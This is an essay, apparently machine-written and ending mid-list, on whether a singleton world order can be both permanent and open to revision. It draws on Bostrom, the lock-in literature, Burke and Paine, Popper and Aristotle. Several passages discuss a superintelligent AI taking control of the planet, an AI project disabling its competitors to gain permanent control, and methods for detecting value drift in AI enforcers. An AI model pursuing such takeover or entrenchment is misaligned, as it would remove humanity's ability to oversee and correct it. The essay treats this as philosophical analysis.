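# Whether a Singleton Can Be Both Permanent and Open to Revision

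## What a singleton is, and what "permanent" and "revisable" mean

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in the early 2000s. No singleton has existed yet. Examples would include a world government that no state or army could defy, or a machine far more intelligent than people that had taken control of the planet. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

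Such an order could outlast any government in history, because nobody would be in a position to overthrow it. It would also make mistakes. People disagree about whether it could continue indefinitely and still be open to correction. Some hold that permanence rules out real revision. Others would fix a framework permanently and leave its contents open, or set a date on which the authority lapses. Still others hold that correction is possible only if independent rivals survive somewhere. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words. "Permanent" has at least two meanings here and "revisable" has several, and whether the two conflict depends a good deal on which meanings are used.

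### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He wrote that the agency at the top could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include anyone close enough to interfere, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

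The agency can take almost any form. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an "upload" (a human mind copied to a computer) enhanced until it dominates the world. He also allowed for singletons without a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those values and the people who hold them would together be an agency in his broad sense. A moral code might also spread by enforcing itself. If the code requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders, then outsiders gain by joining once enough people follow it and can recognize other followers. Eventually everyone may join, and the result would be a singleton if the code is detailed enough to steer world society toward common goals.

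A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democratic state, where many independent people pursue different aims, and noted that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. A ruling machine might enforce only a few background conditions, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A world republic with regular elections and an amendable constitution would be as much a singleton as a global tyranny, so the concept itself doesn't exclude revision by the governed.

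Bostrom put such different things under one word because they can all solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but each party has a reason to press ahead. He listed arms races; a race to colonize space that burns up the resources everyone wants; one group seizing a decisive technology and then harming or dispossessing the rest; and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a terrible outcome. He also listed dangers, chiefly that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Most of these coordination problems do not stay solved. If a disarmament regime lapses, for example, the arms race can begin again. The reason for having a singleton is therefore also a reason to want it to last, at least as long as the problem does.

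### Permanence as an ability and as a guarantee

This definition does not include permanence. Bostrom raised it only at the end of his note, as a tentative forecast that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". The forecast depended on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developing in a way that let the singleton stop internal challengers from emerging.

A paraphrase that circulates in online reference works adds an adverb, describing the agency as "permanently preventing" threats to its supremacy. Taken literally, this would mean that an order that fell to rebels after a thousand years had never been a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, has almost the same sentence without "permanently". Under the corresponding entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity counts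 as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent, with no condition about time or threats.

Bostrom's usage in *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly fits the older definition. He treats the ability to solve all major global coordination problems as a singleton's defining characteristic. He writes in one place about turning a temporary strategic advantage into a "permanent singleton", and in another about a "stable singleton", and both adjectives would be redundant if every singleton were permanent. He also includes a chart on which a singleton with too little capability may have bad luck and go extinct. However, one sentence seems to imply that singletons are permanent, because it describes a leading AI project that turns its head start into "permanent control" by disabling its competitors and establishing a singleton. Most likely, Bostrom expects singletons to last but does not include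 permanence in the definition.

The two wordings correspond to two readings of permanence. On the ability reading, the singleton can defeat every threat to itself for as long as it chooses to continue. On the guarantee reading, the singleton will never end, even by its own decision. To state the difference in symbols, let E(t) mean that the singleton exists at time t, and W(t) that it chooses at time t to continue.

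- Ability: for every t, if E(t) and W(t), then E(t + 1), and this would hold whatever threats arose.
- Guarantee: for every t after the founding, E(t).

An order with the ability also has the guarantee if W(t) holds at every moment, that is, if the order never chooses to stop. Weapons and surveillance do not secure this extra premise, because they determine only what the order can do, not what it wants. Anyone who wants the guarantee must also find a way to ensure that the order never chooses to stop. A weak order could last forever without having the ability, because nobody happened to mount a serious challenge that would have ended it.

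In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws the same distinction between power and will, but about a superintelligent machine. After showing that the machine could form a stable singleton, he notes that this doesn't mean it would, since somebody might have great powers and choose not to use them. He compares this to the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In theory, the United States might have formed a singleton by threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear program, or by negotiating for a United Nations that had no vetoes and held a nuclear monopoly. It did try a version of the negotiation, the Baruch plan of 1946, which Stalin rejected, but it never carried out the threat. This example is about founding a singleton, while the ability reading is about keeping one, but in both cases someone may have the power to do something and not use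 it.

The most detailed argument that long-lived institutions are feasible is also the closest to the ability reading. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) claims that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. These institutions would last until something external stopped them or the values themselves implied that they should stop. In the second case, W(t) turns false. The external limits the paper considers are alien civilizations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical disruptions on the scale of the universe. So even the guarantee reading can be taken seriously only if "never" means "not before physics or outsiders force an end."

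Bostrom's definition also leaves open who the singleton is. Suppose that 60% of the voters in a democratic world republic vote to dissolve it, and the government refuses. If the singleton is the government, the vote is an internal threat, and the ability to prevent threats includes the ability to defeat the voters. If the singleton is the citizenry acting through its constitution, the vote is the singleton's own decision, and the government's refusal is the threat. Which description is correct for a given order depends on who would prevail in such a conflict, and that matters more to whether the order can be revised than anything in the definition.

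### Three accounts of lock-in

Much of the later discussion is about "lock-in", a concept that overlaps with permanence but is not identical to it. Three accounts of lock-in disagree about whether the power to change things is part of its definition.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the idea to classify existential catastrophes, which are losses of humanity's long-term potential. He takes such a loss to mean getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization that survives in a terrible form. Under lock-in, key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change", so the test is whether anyone is able to change them.

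Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, written before his joint paper with Finnveden and Shulman, started from Bostrom's concept of a singleton. He counts an AGI singleton's values as locked in if they do not change over time, and the lock-in as global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth. On this account, a singleton alone does not amount to lock-in. For example, a world republic whose voters keep changing their minds has a single authority but no fixed values.

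In the joint paper, Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterward, because far fewer outcomes keep any real probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of civilizations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event in this sense. Another would occur if many groups sent waves of space colonists in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible, which would lock in the absence of a singleton. Lock-in does not have to last forever. For example, values might hold for a billion years and then change when Earth's descendants meet aliens.

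Finnveden and colleagues object that Ord's simpler phrase, "almost impossible to change", depends on whether some entity has the ability to make a change, so one must first specify which entities count and what their options are. This is hard when someone has built entities to dislike certain changes. For example, an order's police might be machines designed to want the present constitution upheld. They could let it go tomorrow in the sense that nobody forces them to enforce it, but in another sense they never will, because they were made not to want to. Whether the constitution is "almost impossible to change" therefore depends on how one describes the machines' options, while the forecast that it will survive is the same on either description.

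Finnveden and colleagues admit that the predictive definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes one individual's current best guess about society from one that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. The definition depends only on how likely each outcome is, and both societies may have the same likely outcome. Let w be the chance that people come to want a change in some basic value, and s the chance that they get it if they want it. Leaving aside changes that nobody wants, the chance that the value changes is w × s.

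| | Chance that people want a change (w) | Chance that they get it if they do (s) | Chance of change (w × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashly fixed society | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Reflective, open society | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The imagined observer would give the same forecast for both societies and call the value equally locked in. But in half of the rashly fixed society's possible futures, people want a change and almost never get it, while in the open society anyone who wants a change gets it.

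Revisability is mostly a matter of s. An order is revisable if people other than the current officeholders remain able to change its policies, its rulers, its basic rules or the order itself without violence. Ord's phrase is closer to this than the predictive definition is, and specifying whose options count and which means they may use answers part of the objection to it. The remaining part concerns a kind of dystopia Ord describes, which its own inhabitants want, although they are misguided and their world falls far short of what they could have had. If the order itself made them content, by educating them or designing their minds, then w is close to zero because of something the order did. A high s would then be little reassurance, and a definition of revisability based only on what happens when people ask for change would not cover this problem.

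The vocabulary has not settled. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for the case where key features of society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. William MacAskill has more recently preferred "persistent path-dependence", as in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper of that name. These features can change separately. A society could replace its rulers every five years and keep one ideology for a million years, so whether an order is revisable depends on which part of it we mean.

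### Five things that might change

At least five parts of a world order can independently be open or closed to revision: its policies, its officeholders, its rule of change (the rule for amending the other rules, and perhaps itself), its charter as a whole, and the existence of a single authority at the top.

Suppose states found a world federation by treaty. It has a legislature, an elected government and a written charter, and amending the charter takes two thirds of the votes. Bostrom considers something similar in *Superintelligence*, where rival states jointly design an enforcement agency strong enough to act against any of them. He says this agency would in effect have to be a singleton. Consider five changes the federation could undergo: the legislature repeals a tax; voters remove the government; the federation lowers the threshold for amending the charter to three fifths; a constitutional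 convention replaces the charter with a new one; the federation dissolves into independent states.

| Test change | What it revises | Ability reading | Guarantee reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature repeals a tax | Policy | Allows it | Allows it |
| Voters remove the government | Officeholders | Allows it | Allows it |
| The federation amends its voting rule | Rule of change | Allows it | Allows it |
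| A new charter replaces the old | Charter | Allows it | Allows it if a single world authority remains |
| The federation dissolves into independent states | Existence of a single authority | Allows it if the federation so decides | Excludes it |

The two readings clearly differ on whether the federation may dissolve itself. It may under the ability reading, because it had the power to survive and chose not to use it. Under the guarantee reading it may not, even if all its citizens want it to.

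"Allows" in this table means only "is compatible with." A dictatorship that would crush all five changes satisfies the ability reading as well as a federation that would accept them all. An order that satisfies this reading may therefore be completely revisable or not revisable at all, depending on further facts about it, above all who can prevail over the officeholders.

The entry for the new charter depends on what the guarantee covers. If it covers only the existence of some single world authority, a new charter is compatible with it as long as the charter sets up such an authority again. If it covers this particular federation under this particular charter, replacing the charter breaks it. If it is narrowed further to the rule of one party, an election that removes the government would break it too. The more narrowly the guarantee is defined, the fewer of the five changes are compatible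 with it.

A federation is also a convenient case because it has offices and a written text, while Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code has neither. Under such a code, there is no government to vote out, and a person who tries a different rule may lose the better treatment that followers reserve for each other. Policies, rules and charter are not clearly separate, and revision would presumably require many people to change their behavior at the same time. Such an order might be hard to revise even though nobody in it intended to prevent revision.

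Even in the federation, the five changes are less separate than they look in a table, because changes that the guarantee reading allows could lead to the one it excludes. Voters might elect a party that has promised to dissolve the federation. An amendment to the voting rule might let any member state leave by a simple majority of its own citizens. The legislature might repeal the tax that pays for the federation's inspectors. Whoever guaranteed the federation's survival would have to be able to block some repeals, election results and amendments, and would have to decide which ones.

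## The case that permanence excludes real revision

If an order can always defend itself, somebody within it has the last word on any change that might bring it down. Some people conclude from this that such an order cannot be open to real revision. Their argument is a dilemma and needs little beyond Bostrom's definition of a singleton:

1. A singleton can stop every internal threat to its supremacy.
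2. A revision that could end its supremacy is an internal threat.
3. The agency at the top either can stop that revision or cannot.
4. If it can, the revision happens only by its leave.
5. If it cannot, the order is not a singleton.
6. So in a singleton, a revision that could end its supremacy happens only by its leave.

These steps apply equally to a singleton that lasts a week, but a refusal to change matters more when the singleton is permanent. People who are refused a change today can wait if their rulers' power will run out in ten years, but not if the rulers can keep it for as long as they choose. On the ability reading of permanence, a singleton ends only if it chooses not to continue.

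Step 6 still does not show that real revision is impossible. That conclusion needs the further premise that a change made only with permission is not real revision, which is a claim about freedom and does not follow from the definition.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 holds because Bostrom's definition covers internal as well as external threats. The definition therefore excludes some very powerful governments. Suppose a world government could defeat any army or conspiracy, but not a general strike by nine tenths of its citizens. The citizens could end it against its will, so under step 5 it is not a singleton. Someone who wanted a durable world government might still be satisfied with this one, and the dilemma would not count against their position.

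Step 2 is more doubtful. In the last of the five test changes, the world federation dissolves into independent states. If its charter lets the citizens do this by a two-thirds vote, the vote hardly counts as a threat, just as a company isn't under threat when its shareholders follow the rules for winding it up. Step 2 is therefore false of any order in which the citizens themselves are the singleton.

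However, somebody has to decide whether the vote was valid. Suppose 100 million people vote and 66.8 million of them choose dissolution, just over two thirds. The electoral commission then rejects 500,000 of the votes for dissolution as forgeries, which brings the share down to 66.63%, just under two thirds. Either forgers attacked the federation, or the commission did by rejecting genuine ballots. The charter can name a court to settle this, but its ruling has no effect unless the people who command the police obey it or somebody can make them.

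The answer therefore depends on whether the government or the citizens would prevail. If the government would, the vote counts only with its permission, regardless of the charter. If the citizens would, step 6 means only that the federation needs their permission to end. Hardly anyone who cares about revisability would object to that, although a minority that wanted to leave would still need the majority's permission.

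Step 4 claims only that the outcome is up to the singleton, not that the singleton will block whatever it can. A government with overwhelming force might count the votes honestly and leave office, but whether it did so would still be up to the government.

But even this weaker claim may fail. Imagine that a machine enforces the federation's laws, and that its designers built it to continue exactly as long as fewer than two thirds of voters choose dissolution. The machine could defeat everyone on Earth if it tried, but it will never try to defeat a valid vote. "By its leave" suggests a choice that could go either way, but this machine has no such choice, because the voters determine what it will try to do.

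Defenders of the dilemma will ask what keeps the link between the vote and the machine's will in place. If a programmer or a general could cut the link, dissolution requires that person's permission. If the machine could rewrite its own aims, dissolution still requires the machine's permission. But if nobody could cut the link, step 4 is false, and an order could be strong enough to defeat anyone and still have to stop when its voters told it to. Whether such a link can be built depends on engineering and politics, not on the definition of "singleton".

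The dilemma also applies only to revisions that could end the singleton's supremacy, which excludes repealing an ordinary tax. But a broader reading of "could" includes more revisions, since some repeals and elections can lead to dissolution. If the government decides which revisions are dangerous, the dilemma in practice applies to any revision the government fears.

### Correction by others and changing one's own mind

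A singleton might also correct itself. Suppose the federation's government studies the effects of a tax, concludes that the tax does harm, and repeals it. Now suppose the government still believes in the tax, but voters elect a new government that doesn't. Unlike self-correction, correction by others can work while the party at fault is still sure that it is right.

People who think permanence excludes real revision count only correction by others as real. Their main reason is that an agent checking its own work relies on the same beliefs and values that may have led it astray. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine ruling as a singleton might deliberately increase the diversity of the society under it, if that would help it achieve its goals. This would be real self-correction, because the machine might discover better methods, but it would judge them by the goals it already had.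 If those goals were mistaken, better methods of achieving them would make things worse.

A second reason is that the people who suffer from a mistake often know about it before those who made it, and have more reason to want it fixed. If an agent is the only one that can correct its mistakes, it decides whether to listen to those people, when to act, and how far to go.

Neither reason shows that correction by others generally gives better results. Voters can replace a good policy with a bad one, and a patient, reflective ruler might fix more of its own errors than an electorate would. But correction by others can protect against mistakes that a ruler is unable or unwilling to see, though it will sometimes overrule a ruler who was right. This protection matters more the longer the ruler would otherwise stay in place.

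The distinction also depends on who counts as part of the agent. When a country votes out its government, the country has changed its own mind, but others have corrected the government. If the singleton is the whole citizenry, no outsiders remain to correct it, so "others" has to mean people who do not currently hold office, as it does in the definition of revisability.

### Power that its holder does not use

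A change made with permission still happens, so we need a reason not to count it as real revision. One reason comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, citing the philosopher Philip Pettit among others. On many liberal theories, people are free to the extent that they have options and nobody interferes with them, but republicans think this is not enough. They hold that one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used.

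In a standard example, a kind master lets his slave do anything. The slave faces no interference, but he still depends on the master's mood and has reason to keep him happy. A federation whose government would accept a vote to dissolve, but could also ignore it, puts its citizens in a similar position. The government might never refuse them, but before each vote they would still have to consider what it was likely to tolerate.

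Republicans, then, object to revision that happens only by the singleton's leave, because they object to uncontrolled power. If voters fix what the singleton wants, as with the machine that must obey a valid vote, they control its power and it does not dominate them. The republican argument therefore applies to a singleton that can choose whether to yield, but it does not show that every singleton must have that choice.

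It is also unclear how much the objection should count. Schmidt and Barrett note that recent theorists in this tradition often treat freedom as a good that comes in degrees, rather than as an absolute limit on what anyone may do. Domination by a singleton would then be a harm to weigh against whatever harms the singleton prevents. If the alternative is a world in which several states can each destroy everyone else's cities, people in it also live under power they do not control.

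According to Schmidt and Barrett, some republicans extend the idea to relations between generations. On this view, earlier generations dominate later ones because they have power over the lives of later generations, who cannot control it. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments can rule future people at all, because future people can repeal or modify the laws we pass. This is a good answer for ordinary legislation, but it does not cover a singleton that would stop future people from repealing anything important. Whether a generation may set up such an order is a much older question.

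### Burke and Paine on binding posterity

In the Revolution of 1688, the English replaced King James II with William and Mary. The members of Parliament then submitted, in the name of the people, "themselves, their heirs and posterities, for ever" to the new monarchs. On November 4, 1789, the dissenting minister Richard Price preached a sermon claiming that the Revolution had given the people of England the right to choose their own governors, dismiss them for misconduct, and frame a government for themselves.

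In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke, a member of the House of Commons, argued that even if the English had possessed a right to elect their kings before 1688, they had then solemnly renounced it "for themselves and for all their posterity forever." In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine replied that no parliament or generation could have the right or the power to bind posterity to the end of time, and that any clause attempting to do so was void. He called the wish to govern "beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies.

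Paine allowed that the Parliament of 1688 had a right to settle matters for itself and the people it represented, but he said it had simply assumed the right to control their descendants. He argued that the dead and the unborn can never meet, so it is hard to see how either could owe the other obedience. In English law, nobody, not even Parliament, could bind an individual's personal freedom past the age of 21, so he found it strange to think that Parliament could bind all posterity. He also pointed out that Parliament had expelled James for claiming power over the living that nobody had given him, and then claimed a similar power over people who did not yet exist.

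Burke's position was more flexible than those clauses suggest. He held that a state without some means of change has no means of conserving itself, and he described English liberties as an "entailed inheritance". An entail legally passes an estate down a family and stops any one owner from selling it. In his view, each generation may repair and improve the constitution but holds it in trust and must hand it on. His reason was partly practical, since he thought the men of 1688 wanted their revolution to be "a parent of settlement, and not a nursery of future revolutions".

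Burke also distinguished what a sovereign power is able to do from what it may rightly do. *Burke and the French Revolution I* (Canavan, 1999) quotes him as admitting that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to set limits to the "mere abstract competence" of Parliament. But he thought there were moral limits. The House of Lords was not morally competent to dissolve the House of Commons, or even itself, and a king could abdicate for himself but not for the monarchy. The parts of the state had to keep their engagements to one another and to everyone with a serious interest in those engagements.

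Burke and Paine therefore disagree about whether the world federation may be dissolved. Burke held that a generation may bind its successors to the basic form of the constitution for as long as its terms are observed and they remain the same political body. He would presumably deny that the legislature may dissolve the federation, or that its citizens may do so whenever they please, because he thought a state was more than a trading partnership that its members could end at will. His view resembles the guarantee reading of permanence but turns it into a duty, so that the order ought never to end itself, even if it could. For Paine, a generation may leave its successors laws but may not oblige them to keep any, and "that which a whole nation chooses to do it has a right to do," so the federation's citizens could dissolve it at any time.

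Canavan points out that Burke and Paine never really debated. In a sequel published in 1791, Burke quoted several pages of Paine without naming him, and he ignored the second part of Paine's book. Burke could have made a good reply. Suppose some states gave up their armies because the federation promised to protect them. If the next generation dissolves the federation in an afternoon, it breaks a promise those states relied on for their safety. Paine's principle leaves little room for that kind of reliance. The reply supports requiring notice, compensation or a slow procedure, but it is hard to get from there to a union that nobody may ever leave.

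French revolutionaries wrote Paine's side of the argument into a constitutional text. Article 28 of the National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* (1793) gives a people the right at all times to review, reform and alter its constitution, and adds that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. (Thomas Jefferson had already proposed that laws should lapse after 19 years.) A draft of the *Constitution française* went further and called all hereditary office absurd and tyrannical. Voters ratified the constitution of 1793, Article 28 included, in a referendum, but the Convention suspended it for the duration of the war and it never took effect.

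The declaration also included a remedy in Article 35, which makes insurrection a right and "the most indispensable of duties" when a government violates the people's rights. A singleton can by definition defeat an insurrection, so its people might have the right described in Article 28 but no means of enforcing it.

Paine's argument has a related gap, because it assumes that people's power ends when they die. He said that past generations have neither the right nor the power to rule later ones. This was true of the Parliament of 1688. The Bill of Rights, which contains the promise of submission "for ever", is still on the statute book, but Parliament has amended it without a revolution. The *Succession to the Crown Act 2013*, for example, deleted words that had barred anyone married to a Catholic from the throne. But a singleton's founders might leave behind an agency that kept enforcing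 their wishes, or might not die at all. Schmidt and Barrett mention the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that AI surveillance and life extension could let dictators hold on to power for a very long time. Either possibility would give the founders the power over later generations that Paine said they lacked, though not the right.

### Lasting without binding anyone

The best reply to the case against permanence is that an institution can last without obliging anybody to keep it. Paine himself wrote that an unrepealed law stays in force "not because it cannot be repealed, but because it is not repealed", and that the failure to repeal it passes for consent. Suppose any citizen of the world federation may petition for a vote on dissolution, and every such vote fails for ten thousand years. The federation would have lasted longer than any state in history, and each generation would have kept it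 by choice. It would meet Burke's ideal of a "permanent body composed of transitory parts" without the duty he thought that ideal needed.

This reply refutes the claim that a lasting order must be impossible to revise. It also fits the ability reading of permanence, though not the guarantee reading.

But the reply works only if repeal was possible. Paine said that clauses claiming to be immortal "preclude consent", because people can't be said to accept what they may not refuse. It can be hard to tell whether repeal was possible. Suppose a second federation has the same charter, but its government has secretly decided to reject enough ballots to overturn the result if dissolution ever wins. As long as the votes keep failing, the two federations have identical histories. Citizens of the second would find this out only if they voted for dissolution. So ten thousand years of failed votes, though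 good evidence that most people wanted the federation, are rather poor evidence that they could have ended it.

Even after the reply, the dilemma proves that nobody can end a singleton if whoever is able to prevail inside it resists. A clause in the charter cannot change this, because it has no more force than the people or machines that would carry it out. Founders therefore cannot promise both that no one will ever be able to overthrow the order and that citizens will be able to end it even if it resists. They can promise that the order won't resist, or give citizens control over what it chooses to do, but the citizens' power to end it is then only as secure as that promise or control.

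## The case for a permanent framework with changeable contents

Founders who want a lasting order but don't trust their own judgment could make very little of it permanent. They could leave the laws, the rulers and most of the charter to the citizens, and use the order's overwhelming power only to protect the citizens' means of making changes. Supporters accept that nobody can end a singleton that resists, so they want one that accepts the results of votes while still resisting coups.

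Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman briefly suggest something like this in *AGI and Lock-in*. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also warn that founders would need some of the same techniques that could lock in much more specific values. Their paper is mainly about whether very stable institutions are feasible, so it doesn't give a method for choosing which sources of change to allow.

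### Stable against what?

A bridge can be stable against wind and still fall in an earthquake. Institutions are similar, so it helps to list the things that might disturb one and consider them separately. Suppose the question is whether the basic rules of the world federation would change:

| Disturbance | Completely frozen order | Framework with endorsed exceptions | Typical democracy today |
|---|---|---|---|
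| Invasion or coup | No change | No change | Sometimes changes |
| The enforcers gradually lose their loyalty | No change | No change | Sometimes changes |
| A valid vote by the required majority | No change | Changes | Changes |
| A widely accepted conclusion from moral reflection | No change | Changes, if the charter provides a route | Changes, if politicians act on it |

Let D be the set of all possible disturbances and A the set of endorsed ones. The framework is stable in the intended sense if its basic rules very probably survive any disturbance in D that isn't in A. This doesn't tell us how long the rules will last, because citizens might change them next week in a way that A includes. This definition therefore fits the ability reading of permanence, and it fits Finnveden and his colleagues' condition that an institution may last until its own values imply that it should stop.

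This kind of security might even help critics. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting. If its enforcers were truly loyal, it would also have little reason to control which ideas people spread, because it wouldn't face the threat of an uprising that leads many governments to censor. Its officeholders might still censor because they feared losing an election.

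However, a disturbance outside A can act through a route inside it. Suppose officials falsely report an attack on the federation, and frightened voters give them emergency powers by the required majority. The change came from both a vote, which the charter endorses, and a fraud, which it doesn't. Whoever judges whether votes are valid, like the electoral commission in the disputed dissolution vote, would therefore have to check whether voters were manipulated as well as look for forged ballots.

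Moral reflection is harder to protect than voting because nobody can count it. Finnveden and his colleagues describe ways for an institution to detect drift in the values of its AI systems. One is to give a less-informed copy of a system a short, faithful summary of what a better-informed copy now thinks. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, this suggests drift. But the test can also mistake moral improvement for drift. A slaveholder in 1700, given a faithful summary of an abolitionist's views, might have been just as confident that the abolitionist had abandoned a sacred rule about property. Finnveden and his colleagues warn that these techniques can suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes almost everyone would want to avoid.

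William MacAskill offers a possible way around this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He says the values that persist might include some that "contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time." Founders could fix the recipe and leave its results open. For example, they might require any new moral principle to survive twenty years of public argument and then win a vote. Judges would check whether people had followed the procedure, without having to agree with the conclusion. But the recipe also influences the results. If people's conclusions depend on which arguments they hear first, the founders affect the outcome by choosing the order.

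### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that we may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he called the "lock-in paradox." He wanted a "morally exploratory" world, in which societies try different ways of living and the better ideas gradually win. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of the book, lists some of what he thought this would need: free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave bad societies for better ones, and perhaps charter cities with their own experimental laws.

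Such a world doesn't maintain itself. One city might close its borders to stop its people from leaving, or conquer its neighbors. If somebody has to be strong enough to prevent this everywhere and permanently, the exploratory world needs something close to a singleton. Yet the same review lists establishing a world government as an example of value lock-in, the problem the exploratory world is meant to avoid.

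The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argued that anyone who values cultural flexibility should study the practices and institutions that prevent empire and keep many cultures alive. He also held that a plurality of values doesn't require permanent war. This criticism isn't an objection to a permanent framework itself, but it does mean that anyone who proposes to lock in some institutions has to say which ones and who would keep them in place.

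MacAskill had another reason to want the framework to be reliable. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he wrote that if everyone could be sure nobody would lock in their values, nobody would feel pressure to do it first. Rivals who trusted this assurance could stop racing and take more care. An assurance that might disappear after the next election would reassure them less, and they might keep preparing for the race in secret.

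The philosopher Karl Popper described two older problems of the same kind in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In the paradox of tolerance, as Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains it, a society that tolerates even the intolerant risks having them destroy its tolerance, so it apparently has to compromise. Popper preferred to argue with intolerant people as long as that worked, but he claimed a right to suppress them if they refused to argue and turned to violence. In the paradox of democracy, a majority votes to give power to a tyrant, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule or using force.

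Popper answered the second paradox by defining democracy as a system in which people can dismiss their government without bloodshed, rather than as majority rule. He thought a consistent democratic constitution should rule out only changes that would endanger its democratic character, but acknowledged that a majority might destroy democratic institutions anyway. A singleton could in principle prevent those changes where the states Popper had in mind could not. Defenders of a permanent framework see this power as the framework's main attraction.

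In each of the three paradoxes, a practice leaves many outcomes open, including the end of the practice itself. Suppose 100 generations each choose among ten arrangements, one of which is a tyranny that no later generation can remove. If the third generation chooses the tyranny, the first three generations have ten options each and the other 97 have only one, for a total of 127. If a framework excludes the tyranny from the start, every generation has nine options, for a total of 900. Counting options is a crude way to measure freedom, but it shows why someone who cares about open choices might want to exclude one option.

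Paine's two principles conflict when a nation unanimously chooses a permanent tyrant. The nation has a right to do as it chooses, but this choice binds the next generation, and Paine holds that no generation may bind the next. Defenders of the framework can therefore claim his support for excluding that choice, but not for excluding much else.

### What lasts if everything can be replaced

A singleton may not need the means of change to survive, so Burke's remark that a state without them lacks the means of its conservation may not support this position. His advice is sound for governments that have to fear rebellion, but a singleton doesn't. Finnveden and his colleagues even think that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years with no economic or technological progress at all.

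Even a permanent federation may need to change its charter to keep doing what its founders wanted. Suppose the charter bans a list of weapons, and someone invents a deadlier weapon that isn't on the list. The federation could enforce the ban forever without protecting anyone from the new weapon. The ban can keep serving its purpose only if someone is able to change its text.

But if citizens may change any part of the text, it becomes unclear what has lasted. If a charter has 100 articles and citizens replace one of the original articles every ten years, none of the originals will be left after a thousand years, even though no one ever abolished the charter. One could call this a single federation that lasted a thousand years or a series of slightly different ones.

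Aristotle considered a similar question in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 3). When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honor the old regime's agreements, saying that the tyrant, not the city, had made them. Aristotle thought that judging this required knowing when a city is still the same city. A shared territory isn't enough, because one could build a wall around the whole Peloponnese without making it one city. A continuous population isn't enough either. He held that a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so it becomes a different city when its constitution changes in kind, just as the same singers form a different chorus when they perform tragedy instead of comedy.

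This helps with the fourth test change, in which a constitutional convention replaces the federation's charter. Aristotle used "constitution" to mean chiefly the arrangement of offices and who holds supreme power, which is broader than any document. If the new charter moves the capital and adds a second chamber but leaves power with the voters, the federation is the same on his view. If the new charter gives power to the hundred richest families, the federation is a new one, even if it keeps the old name, flag and treasury. On this account, a guarantee that "the federation" will last would permit the first charter and exclude the second.

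Aristotle's test is less useful for gradual change. Citizens might approve a hundred small increases in the property a person must own to vote, and end up with rule by the rich even though no single increase seemed to change the kind of constitution they had. Whoever guarantees the federation has to decide at what point in that series the constitution has become a different kind.

Where they draw the line affects how much the guarantee is worth. Forethought's essay warns that if we are too permissive about what counts as persisting, almost anything will count as lock-in. One of MacAskill's own examples has this problem. He suggests that the American Founders caused some of their liberal values to last for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form." The Constitution they wrote protected slavery, which a later amendment abolished. If we say that the same values lasted through that change,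 then values can be revised a great deal and still last, but people who are promised that they will last don't learn much about what they will get.

Aristotle separated the question of whether a new constitution makes a new city from the question of whether that city should honor the old one's agreements. This distinction helps the states that gave up their armies in return for the federation's protection. Even if a new charter created a new federation, that federation might still owe them protection, so they could rely on the promise without insisting that the old charter last forever.

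### A minimal core

Defenders of a permanent framework could draw the line by fixing only what people need in order to correct everything else. A small core might consist of three rules:

1. Anyone may criticize the rulers, the laws and these three rules.
2. People outside office can remove the rulers peacefully, at regular intervals.
3. Nobody, including a majority, may give any person or group power that later citizens couldn't take back.

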